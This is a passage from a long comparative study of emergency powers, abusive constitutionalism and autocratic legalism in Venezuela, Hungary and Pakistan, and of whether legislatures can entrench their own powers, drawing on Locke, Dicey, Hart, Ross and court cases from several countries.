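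Parliament extended the emergency six times. It ended on 1 November 2017, after parliament had put versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. The votes gave the government's measures a recent democratic mandate and improved the law in places, but they did little to restrain the government. In New Caledonia in May 2024, by contrast, the government let a state of emergency expire after 12 days without asking for an extension.

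### Why courts resisted or deferred

American judges were most willing to rule against the president when they could decide a case by interpreting a word. The tariff case depended on the meaning of "regulate", the Chicago case on "regular forces", and the Texas panel's ruling on "invasion". A judge can then stop the president without contradicting him about the facts. Judges are much less willing to say that an emergency does not exist. Diamond notes that courts often treat direct challenges to a declaration as political questions, which they leave to the elected branches. The Portland judge did examine the facts, but her case concerned a law that set a condition for using the Guard.

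The wording of the old statutes therefore matters. The Hong Kong ordinance allowed any regulation the executive thought desirable, so judges could not strike down the mask ban by reading the ordinance more narrowly. They had to rely on the constitution, and the higher courts deferred to the government. The American provisions that require only a declaration pose the same problem. Diamond wants judges to look harder at whether an emergency is a pretext, by allowing more evidence and testing the government's reasons.

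Roberts also counted long disuse against the executive, noting that no president had used the economic powers act for tariffs in half a century. The government's concession that the president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime mattered too. Presidents do, however, claim their own authority over foreign affairs and the armed forces, and Judge James Ho argued in the Alien Enemies Act case that courts must defer when a president declares an invasion. Courts are therefore likely to defer more on a revived law about force than on one about taxes, though the Chicago case shows that the government can still lose.

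Even a successful challenge can come late. Importers paid the tariffs for about a year before the final ruling, and the men sent to El Salvador were already in prison when the Supreme Court required notice before removal.

### Bills that would require approval

Several American bills would make emergencies expire unless Congress approves them. In 2019 Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, proposed ending a declared emergency after 30 days unless both houses approved it, and requiring another vote for every annual renewal. The House passed a similar rule in December 2021 as part of a larger bill, by 220 votes to 208, but the Senate never voted on it. Diamond writes that these efforts came to nothing, and he expects Trump to veto any new attempt.

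Under such a rule, the Senate's 51 to 48 vote on Canada would have defeated an extension. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026) argues instead for restoring Congress's old power to cancel executive action without the president's signature, but that would require either a constitutional amendment or the Supreme Court abandoning *Chadha*.

Critics object that a divided Congress might let a necessary measure lapse. Thirty days leaves time for an urgent response, but dozens of annual votes on sanctions would burden Congress, and an accidental lapse could release a hostile government's assets. Lee's bill therefore exempted emergencies that rely only on the economic powers act. The exemption answers the objection but leaves many emergencies outside the bill's limits, because presidents invoke that law more than any other.

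Another objection is that a president's party will approve whatever he asks for. The French votes support this, but they followed a massacre, and a majority might be less willing to approve an emergency over trade deficits. A president could also let an emergency lapse and declare a new one on the same facts. The bills are meant to forbid this, but courts would have to judge whether the facts were the same.

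A 1973 law lets the president use the Washington, D.C., police for 30 days unless Congress extends the period. Trump tested this limit in 2025, when he took over the police and threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control. Goitein notes that none of the 137 provisions available in a national emergency gives the president power over that force. Trump's control ended in September without an extension.

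Most of the bills amend only the 1976 act, so they would not have stopped the Guard deployments or the use of the Alien Enemies Act, neither of which requires a declaration under the 1976 act. To apply the same rule to troop deployments, Congress would also have to write an expiry date into section 12406 and the Insurrection Act.

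## Autocratic legalism and abusive constitutionalism

A government that revives an old emergency statute doesn't need a new vote. Other elected governments have won votes to pass new laws and constitutions that weaken the institutions meant to check them. Italy's parliament passed a series of such laws in the 1920s. Since 2013, scholars have used the terms "abusive constitutionalism" and "autocratic legalism" for the modern versions.

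### What the two terms mean

In *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013), the American legal scholar David Landau described leaders who amend or replace a constitution to make their country significantly less democratic. Their regimes still hold elections, but the elections are no longer fair.

This definition needs a minimum standard of democracy. In *Abusive Judicial Review*, Landau and Dixon (2020) use the "democratic minimum core", which consists of free and fair elections, the political rights that make them possible, and some independent checks on the elected government. They leave out richer ideals such as social equality because people who support democracy disagree about them. Their later work also requires intent, so a change is abusive only if the people behind it mean to damage the core.

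The term autocratic legalism comes from the political scientist Javier Corrales. *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela* (Corrales, 2015) divides it into the use, abuse and non-use of law in the service of the executive. Use means passing laws that strengthen the executive, often through one clause buried among others that benefit citizens. Abuse means enforcing laws unequally. Venezuelan officials fined independent newspapers and denied them the foreign currency they needed to buy paper, then forgave the fines if a paper changed its editorial line. Non-use means ignoring the law, as when the electoral authority let the ruling party exceed its spending limits. Corrales cites a study of 45,474 Supreme Court rulings since 2005 that found none against the government.

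Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, focuses on the making of new law. She applies the term to leaders who use an election victory and legal change to pursue an illiberal agenda. Her argument depends on distinguishing legalism, which requires only that the legislature pass a law by the proper procedure, from constitutionalism, which also requires that the law's content respect rights and limits on power. These leaders follow the proper procedure in order to escape those constitutional requirements.

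### Coups, hardball and executive aggrandizement

A coup breaks the rules for gaining or keeping power, usually with the help of soldiers. The leaders Landau and Scheppele describe win elections and follow the rules, at least at first, so opponents have no obvious moment to resist.

Hardball politics is also lawful. Politicians who play hardball use their formal powers to the limit and ignore customs of restraint, for example by refusing to consider an opponent's nominee for a court. In Scheppele's view, hardball becomes autocracy when a government starts removing the entrenched checks on its own power. A party that only plays hardball can expect its rivals to use the same tactics after the next election.

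"Executive aggrandizement" is the closest related idea. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, uses it for elected executives who weaken the checks on their power step by step. She separates it from military coups and from "executive coups", in which a sitting leader seizes full power at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Her category covers any means of weakening the checks, while Landau's covers only changes made through the constitution and Scheppele's requires a systematic use of law. An executive who weakened a parliament by bribing its members would fit Bermeo's category but neither of the others. Bermeo also finds that today's mix of forms of backsliding is easier to reverse than that of the Cold War.

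### Turning the definitions into tests

Constitutional change is abusive if a government amends or replaces the constitution, the change significantly damages the democratic minimum core in its political setting, and its sponsors intend that damage.

To identify autocratic legalism, one has to look at a government's conduct over time. Scheppele's first warning sign is a "concerted and sustained attack" by an elected leader on the institutions or rules that hold him to account. The next question is whether he makes that attack through validly enacted law. It also helps to check, as Corrales does, whether officials apply the law as strictly to the government's friends as to its opponents.

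### Venezuela's enabling laws

Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in 1999. The legislature, which his supporters dominated, gave him decree power through enabling laws in 1999, 2000, 2007 and 2010, and gave it to his successor, Nicolás Maduro, in 2013. Corrales stresses that Venezuela's autocratic laws passed through constitutional channels, which made them hard to challenge.

None of the five enabling laws amended the constitution, so none meets Landau's test by itself. But the 1999 constitution made the later ones more powerful. Under the 1961 constitution, the legislature could authorize decrees only on economic and financial matters. The new constitution dropped that limit and required a three-fifths vote of the members. It also abolished the Senate, which might have refused to pass such laws.

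The 2007 law covered security and defence. In December of that year, voters narrowly rejected a package of constitutional changes that would have made a popular militia part of the armed forces. In July 2008, on the last day of his decree power, Chávez issued a new armed forces law that established a militia anyway. He did not need the legislature's approval because it had lawfully given up its say over the army in advance.

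The 2010 law is the clearest case of autocratic legalism. That September the governing party won 98 of the 165 seats in the National Assembly, one short of the three fifths needed to grant decree power. In December, weeks before the new members took their seats, the outgoing Assembly gave Chávez decree power for 18 months, a power the new Assembly could have withheld. In 2013 Maduro was also one vote short. The Assembly lifted the immunity of a deputy who had broken with the government, her alternate took the seat, and his enabling bill passed with exactly 99 votes.

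The opposition won the Assembly in December 2015. According to Americas Quarterly, a chamber of the Supreme Court suspended several Indigenous deputies, which led to the court holding the whole Assembly in contempt. Landau and Dixon describe how the court then nullified the Assembly's powers in a series of decisions. The government could now remove the legislature's checks through judges it controlled, without the legislature's consent.

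### Hungary's decree rule

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 per cent of the vote in Hungary's 2010 election and 68 per cent of the seats in its single-chamber parliament. That was enough to amend the constitution, which took a single two-thirds vote. Scheppele recounts how the government wrote a new constitution and put loyalists in control of the media, the prosecutors and the election commission. The government took three years to capture the constitutional court. Changes to parliamentary procedure kept opposition members from speaking on the floor or offering amendments.

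Hungary's parliament passed the coronavirus law of 30 March 2020 by 137 votes to 53. The cabinet had already declared a "state of danger", an emergency in which its decrees lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended them. The new law had no end date. It extended the decrees in advance for as long as the emergency lasted and let the cabinet suspend statutes or depart from them by decree. It also suspended by-elections and made spreading falsehoods that could hinder the response to the epidemic punishable by up to five years in prison.

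The law did contain limits. The cabinet could use its powers only as far as the epidemic required, and parliament could withdraw them at any time. Parliament ended the emergency in June 2020, which the government's defenders took as proof that the critics had been wrong. On the same day, however, it passed another law that allowed the cabinet to declare a medical emergency and issue decrees under it. The cabinet declared a new state of danger in November. In May 2022 parliament amended the constitution to let a war in a neighbouring country justify a state of danger, and the cabinet at once declared one over the war in Ukraine. Parliament kept extending it in the following years.

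The law of March 2020 does not meet Landau's test because it was a statute rather than a constitutional change. The 2022 amendment meets that requirement, but it is hard to show that a new ground for declaring an emergency damages elections by itself. The case fits Scheppele's test more clearly, because the government gained decree power after spending ten years weakening the bodies that might have challenged a decree. Parliament's right to withdraw the power was a weak check while the prime minister's party held two thirds of the seats, as was the Hong Kong legislature's power to annul its executive's regulations, which it was unlikely to use.

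Part of Scheppele's account also fits Hungary poorly. In 2018 she wrote that countries under such leaders have "no state of emergency" and look normal to a casual visitor, but by then Turkey had spent well over a year under emergency decrees. Her more careful wording, that these leaders do not declare an emergency "as a first resort", fits Hungary better.

A later cabinet can end an emergency quickly, and the decrees that depend on it then lapse. But removing the constitutional clause that allows such emergencies requires the votes of two thirds of parliament.

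### Pakistan's 27th Amendment

In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament amended the constitution to put one officer above all three armed services. The army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also became chief of defence forces, and the amendment abolished the separate post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff. An army officer chosen on his recommendation now commands the country's nuclear forces. Five-star officers keep their rank, stay in uniform and are immune from criminal proceedings for life.

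A constitutional amendment in Pakistan needs the votes of two thirds of all members of each house, a stricter threshold than the Weimar constitution set. This one got 64 votes in the Senate, exactly the number required, and 234 in the National Assembly, ten more than required. The government argued that modern warfare needs a unified command, citing the fighting with India in May 2025.

The amendment clearly meets the formal part of Landau's test. Its effect on the democratic core is less obvious, because it changed nothing about elections or parties. The strongest argument that it harmed that core is that it weakened independent checks. It moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new Federal Constitutional Court, and two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest. Pakistan's army has ruled the country directly for about three decades since independence, so protecting its commander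 from the courts is riskier there than in a country without that history. The unified command alone would not make the amendment abusive, because many democracies have one.

Autocratic legalism is a poor fit for Pakistan. Scheppele's definition requires an elected leader who removes the checks on himself, and Bermeo's aggrandizement also concerns elected executives. In Pakistan, elected politicians strengthened an unelected general. Both concepts describe a leader who takes power, so they can miss a legislature that gives power to someone outside politics. The older idea of abdication describes Pakistan's vote better.

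The amendment also made the transfer hard to reverse. Parliament can remove a five-star officer only through the procedure for impeaching the president, which needs two thirds of both houses sitting together. The National Assembly needs only a simple majority to dismiss a prime minister.

### The problem of motive

The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet agrees that intent is the right criterion. In his *Review of Dixon and Landau's Abusive Constitutional Borrowing* (2021), he reasons that almost any constitutional change can improve democracy in one country and weaken it in another. He could think of only three changes that would always be incompatible with democracy: ending elections permanently, letting officials punish any expression at will, and total surveillance.

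His objection is that intent is hard to prove. A party elected on a promise of sweeping reform has only a few years to show results, and its defeated rivals may still control the constitutional court. He argues that such a party could in good faith want to speed up lawmaking or replace the judges. He thinks that Hungary's amendment rules were badly designed but that Fidesz used them lawfully, and that following the rules is not evidence of wanting to destroy democracy.

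Departures from normal procedure can help to show bad faith. Nicaragua's Supreme Court, for example, met in the middle of the night to extend President Daniel Ortega's time in office, and only his supporters on the court knew about the session. But Tushnet thinks such neutral signs settle few cases. He argues that observers ultimately call a reform abusive when they find the government's policies unacceptable.

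Some reforms are ambiguous. Turkey and Hungary each added judges to their constitutional courts while giving the courts many more cases to hear. Scheppele notes that critics could not tell whether the governments were packing the courts or giving them the resources they needed.

Observers can also disagree about a single event. Chávez's supporters won more than 90 per cent of the seats in the assembly that wrote the 1999 constitution, with about 60 per cent of the vote. Scheppele blames the election rules that Chávez designed, while Tushnet blames the opposition for boycotting the election. Scheppele's explanation fits the figures better on the main point. A boycott can explain why the opposition received few votes, but the other 40 per cent of the vote still won under a tenth of the seats, largely because of the rules. The boycott may have widened that gap by leaving those votes scattered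 among independents.

### Selective use and legitimate change

Critics also worry that scholars will apply the labels to governments they dislike. Levinson (2021), in *Assessing "Abusive Constitutionalism"*, asks where the contemporary United States would belong, even without Donald Trump as president, since he has long denied that its constitution is democratic. Landau and Dixon see hints of judicial abuse in the US Supreme Court's refusal to hear claims about partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party.

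The cases also come from across the political spectrum. Scheppele includes left-wing governments in Venezuela and Ecuador alongside right-wing ones in Hungary and Poland. Landau and Dixon also examine Thailand, where between 2005 and 2015 the constitutional courts annulled an election, removed three prime ministers and disqualified the largest party, all of which hurt the populist side. Landau and Dixon use the case to illustrate how hard it is to establish what judges intended.

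I-CONnect's *Putting Abusive Constitutionalism and Populism in Perspective* accepts Landau's diagnosis but calls his remedies "needlessly conservative". It warns that suspicion of new constitutions could discourage popular constitution-making and the pursuit of just change. Dixon and Landau, in *Healing Liberal Democracies*, study how governments can use constitutional change to restore democracy as well as erode it. Reversing an abusive change may itself require an amendment or a new constitution, so a test that condemned every sweeping amendment would protect whatever an autocrat had written into the constitution.

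### Judging several laws together

Defenders of the two concepts answer most of these objections by pointing to the combined effect of several changes. Scheppele's best example is an electoral system built from rules that established democracies already use. American states gerrymander, but they must keep districts nearly equal in size. Germany lets districts differ from the average by up to 15 per cent, but it distributes seats in proportion to the national vote, which cancels most of the effect. A government that combined American gerrymandering with German variation in district size, without either safeguard, could steal an election while citing a democratic precedent for each rule.

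Landau and Dixon likewise refuse to draw up a list of abusive changes. Removing a presidential term limit may do little harm where courts and parties are strong, and a great deal where the president already controls them. They did not count a Costa Rican ruling that loosened such a limit as abusive, partly because nothing else threatened democracy there. Judging changes together also reduces the problem of motive, because a government can offer an innocent reason for one law more easily than for ten that all weaken its opponents.

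The method has two weaknesses. A critic can choose which laws to combine, and the full pattern may appear only later. Landau and Dixon admit that observers can sometimes confirm the damage only after it has happened. *Judicial Reform or Abusive Constitutionalism in Israel* (Roznai, Dixon and Landau, 2023) called Israel's judicial reforms "abusive" or "proto-abusive", partly because of the harm they could do if combined with further limits on the Supreme Court. "Proto-abusive" is a forecast, which governments will dispute.

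Legislators have to vote before the pattern is complete, so when they vote on powers over soldiers and police, asking who could take the power back, and by what majority, is more useful than asking about motive. American war powers raise the same question. Venezuela's Assembly could have answered it in December 2010, when the next Assembly had already been elected. Some countries also let courts strike down an amendment after it passes, though Landau warned in 2013 that would-be autocrats can often evade legal defences against abusive change.

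## Whether a legislature can bind itself against abolishing its powers

Venezuela's outgoing Assembly could grant decree power in December 2010 because no law stopped it from giving away a power that the newly elected members wanted to keep. A legislature could try to prevent such a surrender by passing a rule against it. But if an ordinary majority can repeal the rule, it protects the legislature only until a majority wants to repeal it. Philosophers and judges have long disagreed about whether a legislature can avoid this problem.

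### Locke and Dicey

In the *Second Treatise* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that a legislature cannot transfer the power to make laws. In his view, the people create the legislature, and it has only the powers they gave it. They gave it the power "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators", so it cannot appoint another lawmaker. Locke also thought that someone exposed to the arbitrary will of one man who commands 100,000 others was much worse off than someone exposed to the arbitrary wills of 100,000 separate men.

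Taken literally, Locke's rule would forbid even routine delegation. If it forbids only handing over lawmaking as a whole, it rules out the German act of 1933 and the French law of 1940. But Locke gave no institution the job of stopping such a transfer. He held that altering the legislature dissolves the government, which gives citizens grounds to resist but gives a member of parliament no way to block a bill.

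The Victorian lawyer A. V. Dicey, whose account of the British constitution became the standard one, wrote that Parliament may "make or unmake any law whatever" and that nobody may override its legislation (quoted in *Parliamentary Sovereignty and Written Constitutions in Comparative Perspective*, 2023). It follows that no Parliament can bind its successors, because a later Parliament that could not repeal an earlier law would no longer be sovereign. The Institute for Government's *Review of the UK Constitution* (2023) explains that this applies to procedure as well as content. If Parliament passed a law requiring a two-thirds vote of the House of Commons to give up a check on the army, a later Parliament could repeal that law by a simple majority.

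Dicey's doctrine does not prevent Parliament from surrendering its power either. According to *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015), he thought Parliament could abdicate as long as the next sovereign had the same unlimited power. Under his doctrine, however, Parliament could not protect any of that power from a later majority.

### Continuing and self-embracing sovereignty

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed in 1961 that the idea of unlimited power does not settle whether a parliament can bind itself, because such power can take two forms. A legislature with *continuing* sovereignty can make any law at any time, except one that permanently reduces its own power. A legislature with *self-embracing* sovereignty can make any law, including one that permanently limits or ends its own power. Hart thought the form a country has depends on the rule its judges and officials accept,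 and that British courts had accepted continuing sovereignty. *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (Suber, 1990) builds on Hart's distinction.

A legislature with continuing sovereignty cannot lock in a check on force, but it can repeal any enabling act it passes, as long as it can still meet and vote freely. A legislature with self-embracing sovereignty can lock in the check, but it can also use that power to make an enabling act that gives up the check permanent.

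### An amendment rule used on itself

Written constitutions usually contain a rule for amending them, and a legislature that wants to remove a protection may start by changing that rule. In 1969 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that an amendment rule cannot logically authorize a change to itself. Suppose that a parliament wants to lower its threshold for amendments:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if two thirds of the members approve it.
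2. Two thirds of the members have approved a new rule, under which an amendment is valid if and only if half of them approve it.
3. The new rule is therefore valid.

The new rule contradicts the first premise, and an argument whose conclusion contradicts its premises proves nothing. The obvious reply is that the old rule applied before the change and the new one applies after it. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* gives this reply and attributes the paradox to a logic that does not represent time. Suber does not think this solves the problem, because the new rule gets its authority only from the old one, which must therefore remain in the argument.

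Ross's own solution was an unwritten higher rule that people must obey the authority set up by the amendment clause until it names a successor, and then obey the successor. This removes the contradiction, but under the rule an assembly could also lawfully name a dictator as its successor.

Suber accepts that the contradiction is real but argues that self-amendment can still be lawful, because law is whatever a society accepts as law. By his count, 47 American states had changed their constitutions' amendment clauses, and no court had struck down any of the changes. He also concludes that law "cannot tolerate immutability", so even rules that declare themselves unchangeable can be changed. But his evidence is mostly American, and the Supreme Court of India had voided a change to an amendment clause ten years before his book appeared.

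### Rules about how to legislate

A manner-and-form rule lets a legislature pass any law but requires a special procedure, such as a referendum, for some laws. Its defenders say that it defines who makes up the legislature for those laws, rather than limiting the legislature's power. On this view, if abolishing a chamber requires a referendum, the voters are part of the legislature for that decision.

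In 1922 the Australian state of Queensland abolished its upper house, after the government had filled it with members willing to vote for its abolition. In New South Wales, a conservative government set out to protect that state's upper house, the Legislative Council. The state parliament's *Constitution (Legislative Council) Amendment Act* (1929) provided that no bill to abolish the Council or alter its powers could go to the governor for royal assent until a majority of those voting in a referendum had approved it.

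Late in 1930 a Labor government under Jack Lang passed two bills through both houses, one repealing the 1929 protection and the other abolishing the Council. According to a history of the law firm Allens, the Council let them through because it believed a referendum had to follow. Lang then announced that he would seek royal assent without one. Members of the Council sued, and the courts forbade ministers to present the bills for assent. In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932), the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, upheld the ban. Voters rejected abolition in a 1961 referendum.

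*Trethowan* does not show that a parliament with no legislature above it can bind itself. The judges relied on a British statute of 1865 that let colonial legislatures change their own constitutions only in the "manner and form" that existing law required, so the British Parliament was holding New South Wales to its own rule. Loveland, a British legal scholar, also calls the three-page reasoning distinctly superficial.

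Britain gave up its power to legislate for South Africa in 1931, leaving the country's parliament with no legal superior. The founding constitution still required two thirds of all members of both houses, sitting together, to take the vote from Coloured (mixed-race) citizens of the Cape. In 1951 the government used simple majorities in each house to pass a law moving these voters to a separate roll, and in 1952 the country's highest court unanimously held the law invalid. As *Minister of the Interior v Harris* records, the judges distinguished what Parliament may do from what its component parts may do. Two houses voting separately were not Parliament for this purpose, so the country could be fully sovereign even though its Parliament still had to follow the procedure.

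The Privy Council's *The Bribery Commissioner v. Ranasinghe* (1964) extended this reasoning to Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. Parliament had set up bribery tribunals whose members were not appointed by the independent commission that the constitution prescribed. The law lacked the Speaker's certificate that two thirds of the members had voted for it, so the tribunal that convicted Ranasinghe had no lawful authority. Lord Pearce denied that a legislature has an inherent power to act by a bare majority when its constitution requires more. He added that a two-thirds rule does not reduce Parliament's sovereignty, since it can always pass the law with the required majority.

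Both constitutions came from outside the legislatures they bound, so neither case involved a parliament binding itself. In Britain, which has no such founding document, the question came before the courts in 2005. The Parliament Act of 1911 had let the Commons pass most bills without the consent of the House of Lords after a delay, and in 1949 the Commons used that procedure to shorten the delay itself. According to the House of Lords Library, constitutional lawyers had long disputed whether the 1911 procedure could lawfully amend the 1911 Act. In *Jackson v Attorney General*, opponents of a ban on hunting with dogs, which had been passed under the shortened procedure, argued that the 1911 procedure could not be used this way. The judges upheld both the ban and the 1949 Act.

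Ekins notes in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom* that Lord Hope and Lord Steyn questioned Dicey's doctrine, and that Lord Steyn suggested courts might have to consider refusing to accept an Act that abolished judicial review. Their remarks did not decide the case. But Ekins restates the traditional view that an Act can breach constitutional limits and still be legally valid.

### The two-step evasion

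Lang's two bills are a clear example of how to get around a protective rule: repeal the rule first, then do what it had forbidden. If the 1929 act had protected only the Council and not itself, a court might have accepted the first bill as an ordinary repeal, and nothing would then have prevented the second.

The drafters of the 1929 act had anticipated this, so subsection 6 extended the referendum requirement to any bill that repealed or amended the protecting section itself. Lawyers call this double entrenchment, and the Privy Council blocked both bills because of it.

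Subsection 6 is part of the section it protects, so it protects itself and does not need an endless series of further clauses. Ross would have objected that a rule cannot meaningfully refer to itself, because anyone who tries to spell out what it refers to never finishes. Hart answered that such a rule also refers to other things, which is enough to give it a definite meaning, and Suber thinks Hart was clearly right.

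The British act of 1911 has no double entrenchment. It bars the Commons from using the procedure for passing bills without the Lords to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, but it does not mention a bill that would delete this bar. The Commons could therefore use the procedure first to delete the bar and then to postpone the next election. Most of the judges in *Jackson* resisted this conclusion. *The definition of Parliament after Jackson* argues that it follows from the logic of their decision and that they did not fully explain why it should not. One judge hoped the question would never be tested.

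Clauses that forbid amendment altogether have the same gap when they do not explicitly protect themselves. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) discusses the theory of "double amendment", which the Brazilian jurist Manoel Gonçalves Ferreira Filho openly defended. On this theory, a legislature may first amend the clause that forbids amendment, and then amend whatever that clause protected. The usual answer is that such a clause must implicitly protect itself, because otherwise it would only cause a short delay. This is persuasive, but a drafter can avoid the argument by adding a sentence that says the clause also protects itself.

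Double entrenchment does not stop a legislature from abolishing its powers if it follows the required procedure. Before the German cabinet abolished the Reichsrat in 1934, both protected chambers had unanimously agreed to the law that gave the cabinet the power to do so.

### Entrenchment by ordinary statute

Under accepted doctrine in the United States, Congress cannot make an ordinary law hard to repeal, so an ordinary law cannot secure a check on force against a later Congress. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule 2002) says the Supreme Court treats this rule as an axiom and argues that courts should abandon it. Legislatures already bind their successors when they borrow money, sign contracts or build a dam. In Posner and Vermeule's view, a law that only two thirds of each house could repeal is another way to do this, useful whenever a promise has to be credible. Under their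 approach, Congress could require a two-thirds vote to give up its say over troop deployments.

Critics, including the law professor Erwin Chemerinsky, replied that the Constitution lets every Congress make law by ordinary majorities in both houses with the president's signature, and that an entrenched statute takes this power away from later Congresses. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport proposed a compromise they called symmetric entrenchment, under which a legislature may require a two-thirds vote to repeal a law only if two thirds voted to pass it. This stops a bare majority from locking in its preferences just before it loses power, as Venezuela's Assembly might have wished to do.

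Symmetry is less useful against panic, since the 2001 authorization of force would have passed any such test. A legislature could also entrench the surrender of a check instead of the check itself. If Congress could entrench its control over the army, it could entrench an open-ended authorization of force in the same way.

Congress can produce a similar effect without an entrenching clause. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, in which a legal rule makes change harder, from functional entrenchment, in which politicians get the same result by other means, such as gerrymandering or restricting who may vote. They find the case for policing only the formal kind "uneasy". American war powers support their doubts. Courts would probably refuse to enforce a statute that required a two-thirds vote of Congress to repeal an authorization of force, but a president who wants to keep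 the authorization can already impose that requirement by vetoing the repeal.

### Amendments that destroy a constitution

Carl Schmitt argued in 1928 that an amending power could not destroy a constitution's identity, and he sharpened the argument in *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932). He reasoned that people owe obedience to a majority's laws because every party has an equal chance of becoming the majority, so a party that wins power legally and then denies its rivals that chance destroys the reason for obeying its laws. Schmitt therefore rejected the prevailing view that two thirds of the Reichstag could change anything, which he thought made the constitution neutral to the point of suicide.

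He proposed relying on the president, who was already ruling by decree, and a year later he defended the Enabling Act as the provisional constitution of a new Germany. His conduct shows that the argument has little effect when nobody has the authority to apply it, though it does not prove the argument wrong. The French clause of 1884 that protected the republic had the same weakness.

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, limits how it can be amended and creates a court to apply those limits. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' participation in principle in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the separation of powers. Article 79 also requires every amendment to change the constitution's wording expressly, so a law can no longer depart from the constitution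 merely because two thirds voted for it. In the Bundestag, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of all members, not just of those present. For ordinary delegation, Article 80 requires any law that lets the executive make rules to specify their content, purpose and scope. An act worded like that of 1933 would violate Article 79(3), the requirement to change the wording expressly, and Article 80.

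The protection is narrower for particular checks on force. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that armed deployments generally need the Bundestag's approval in advance. An ordinary law cannot remove this requirement, but a constitutional amendment might, because Article 79(3) does not name it. The court has also read Article 79(3) narrowly. In 1970 it upheld an amendment that let a body chosen by parliament replace the courts in reviewing secret surveillance, with three judges dissenting.

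India's constitution contains no unamendable clause. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that Parliament may amend any article but may not alter the constitution's "basic structure". Two years later the court used this doctrine to strike down a clause that put the election of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi beyond judicial review.

Her government responded with a version of the two-step evasion. In 1976 Parliament amended the amendment clause to declare that its amending power had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. The court struck down both changes in *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* in 1980, reasoning that the holder of a limited power cannot use that power to make it unlimited. The ruling in effect gives India's parliament continuing sovereignty in Hart's sense, although judges decide what it must not give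 up.

In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down a law calling a referendum on whether Álvaro Uribe, a popular president, could run for a third consecutive term. The constitution allowed the court to review such a law only for procedural defects, and it found several, including campaign spending far above the legal limit. It also held, by seven votes to two, that Congress and the voters could amend the constitution but not replace it with a different one, and that a third term would have weakened the bodies meant to check the president. The court had reasoned in an earlier case that a lack of competence is a procedural defect, since no procedure can be valid if the body following it has no power to act.

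Reading a limit on judicial review this way has dangers, because judges who can void an amendment can block democratic reform as well as abdication, and no later vote can easily correct them. Turkey's Constitutional Court did something similar in 2008, when it struck down amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at universities, although the constitution limited it to reviewing the form of amendments. The risk is smaller when the constitution itself lists what cannot be amended, as Germany's does, than when judges decide this case by case. But a written list protects only against the dangers its drafters foresaw.

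### Enforcing a legal bar

When the court ruled against the South African government in 1952, Prime Minister D. F. Malan announced the same day that neither Parliament nor the people would "be prepared to acquiesce" in the ruling, according to liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*. Parliament then passed an act that made Parliament itself a court with power to overrule the judges, and the judges voided that act too. In 1955 the government, now under a new prime minister, enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, mostly its own supporters, and raised the number of judges who heard constitutional cases from five to eleven. It then won the two-thirds vote it needed, and the enlarged court upheld the result with one dissent.

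The South African rule protected voters for about four years and forced the government to rebuild two institutions in public. But it set the required share of the vote without restricting who could add members to the legislature. The government in Pretoria moved closer to two thirds by adding members, as the government in Berlin had done by removing them.

Sri Lanka's government bypassed the two-thirds rule. In 1972 the members of its parliament met as a constituent assembly and adopted a new constitution without following the old one's amendment procedure. The new constitution left out a clause that had protected minorities from discriminatory laws, and no court had authority to enforce the old constitution's terms against it.

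Uribe, by contrast, accepted the Colombian ruling, and his former defence minister won the election that followed. The court reviewed referendum laws automatically, which strengthened its position because no one had to sue. In New South Wales the courts could act only because members of the threatened chamber sued. If every member of a legislature agrees to its abolition, there may be no one to sue unless the law lets ordinary citizens bring the case.

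Judges can also remove the protection themselves. The constitution of Honduras forbade any amendment of its one-term limit for presidents, but in 2015 the Supreme Court declared the ban on re-election inapplicable, and President Juan Orlando Hernández ran again and took a second term. India's government tried to influence its court through appointments. Within days of the 1973 ruling, it passed over three senior judges from the majority and made one of the dissenters chief justice.

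In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks how constitutional arrangements withstand opposition from powerful people who could ignore them. Part of the answer is that parties, officials and citizens build their plans around an arrangement and expect others to keep to it, so even those who dislike it stand to lose by breaking it. On this account, a legal bar works best where people already rely on it, and worst when it is new or when the government can replace those who would object.

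Since 1968, Article 20 of Germany's constitution has given all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if neither the courts nor any other remedy is available. This is close to Locke's answer and, like his, depends on enough people being able and willing to refuse.

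## Emergency rules that keep the legislature in place

The 1968 amendments that gave Germans a right of resistance also added detailed rules for war to the constitution. The drafters accepted that a government under attack needs extra powers, and tried to ensure that a parliament would still exist to take those powers back. To this end, constitutions can forbid the government to dissolve parliament, restrict what parliament may hand over, name a substitute in case parliament cannot meet, make the powers lapse on a set date, or raise the majority needed to renew them.

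A ban on dissolution does little if the members cannot end the emergency. Article 16 of the French constitution of 1958 lets the president take whatever measures a grave threat requires. While he uses these powers, parliament has the right to sit and he may not dissolve the National Assembly. Charles de Gaulle used the article in April 1961, when generals in Algeria rebelled. The rebellion collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September, and parliament could not vote to withdraw them.

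### Germany's rules for a state of defence

Article 80 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* forbids open-ended delegation in peacetime as well as in war. Every regulation must name the law it rests on, so that a judge can check whether it stays within the content, purpose and scope that the law allows. Stresemann's enabling act of October 1923 would have been too vague to satisfy Article 80.

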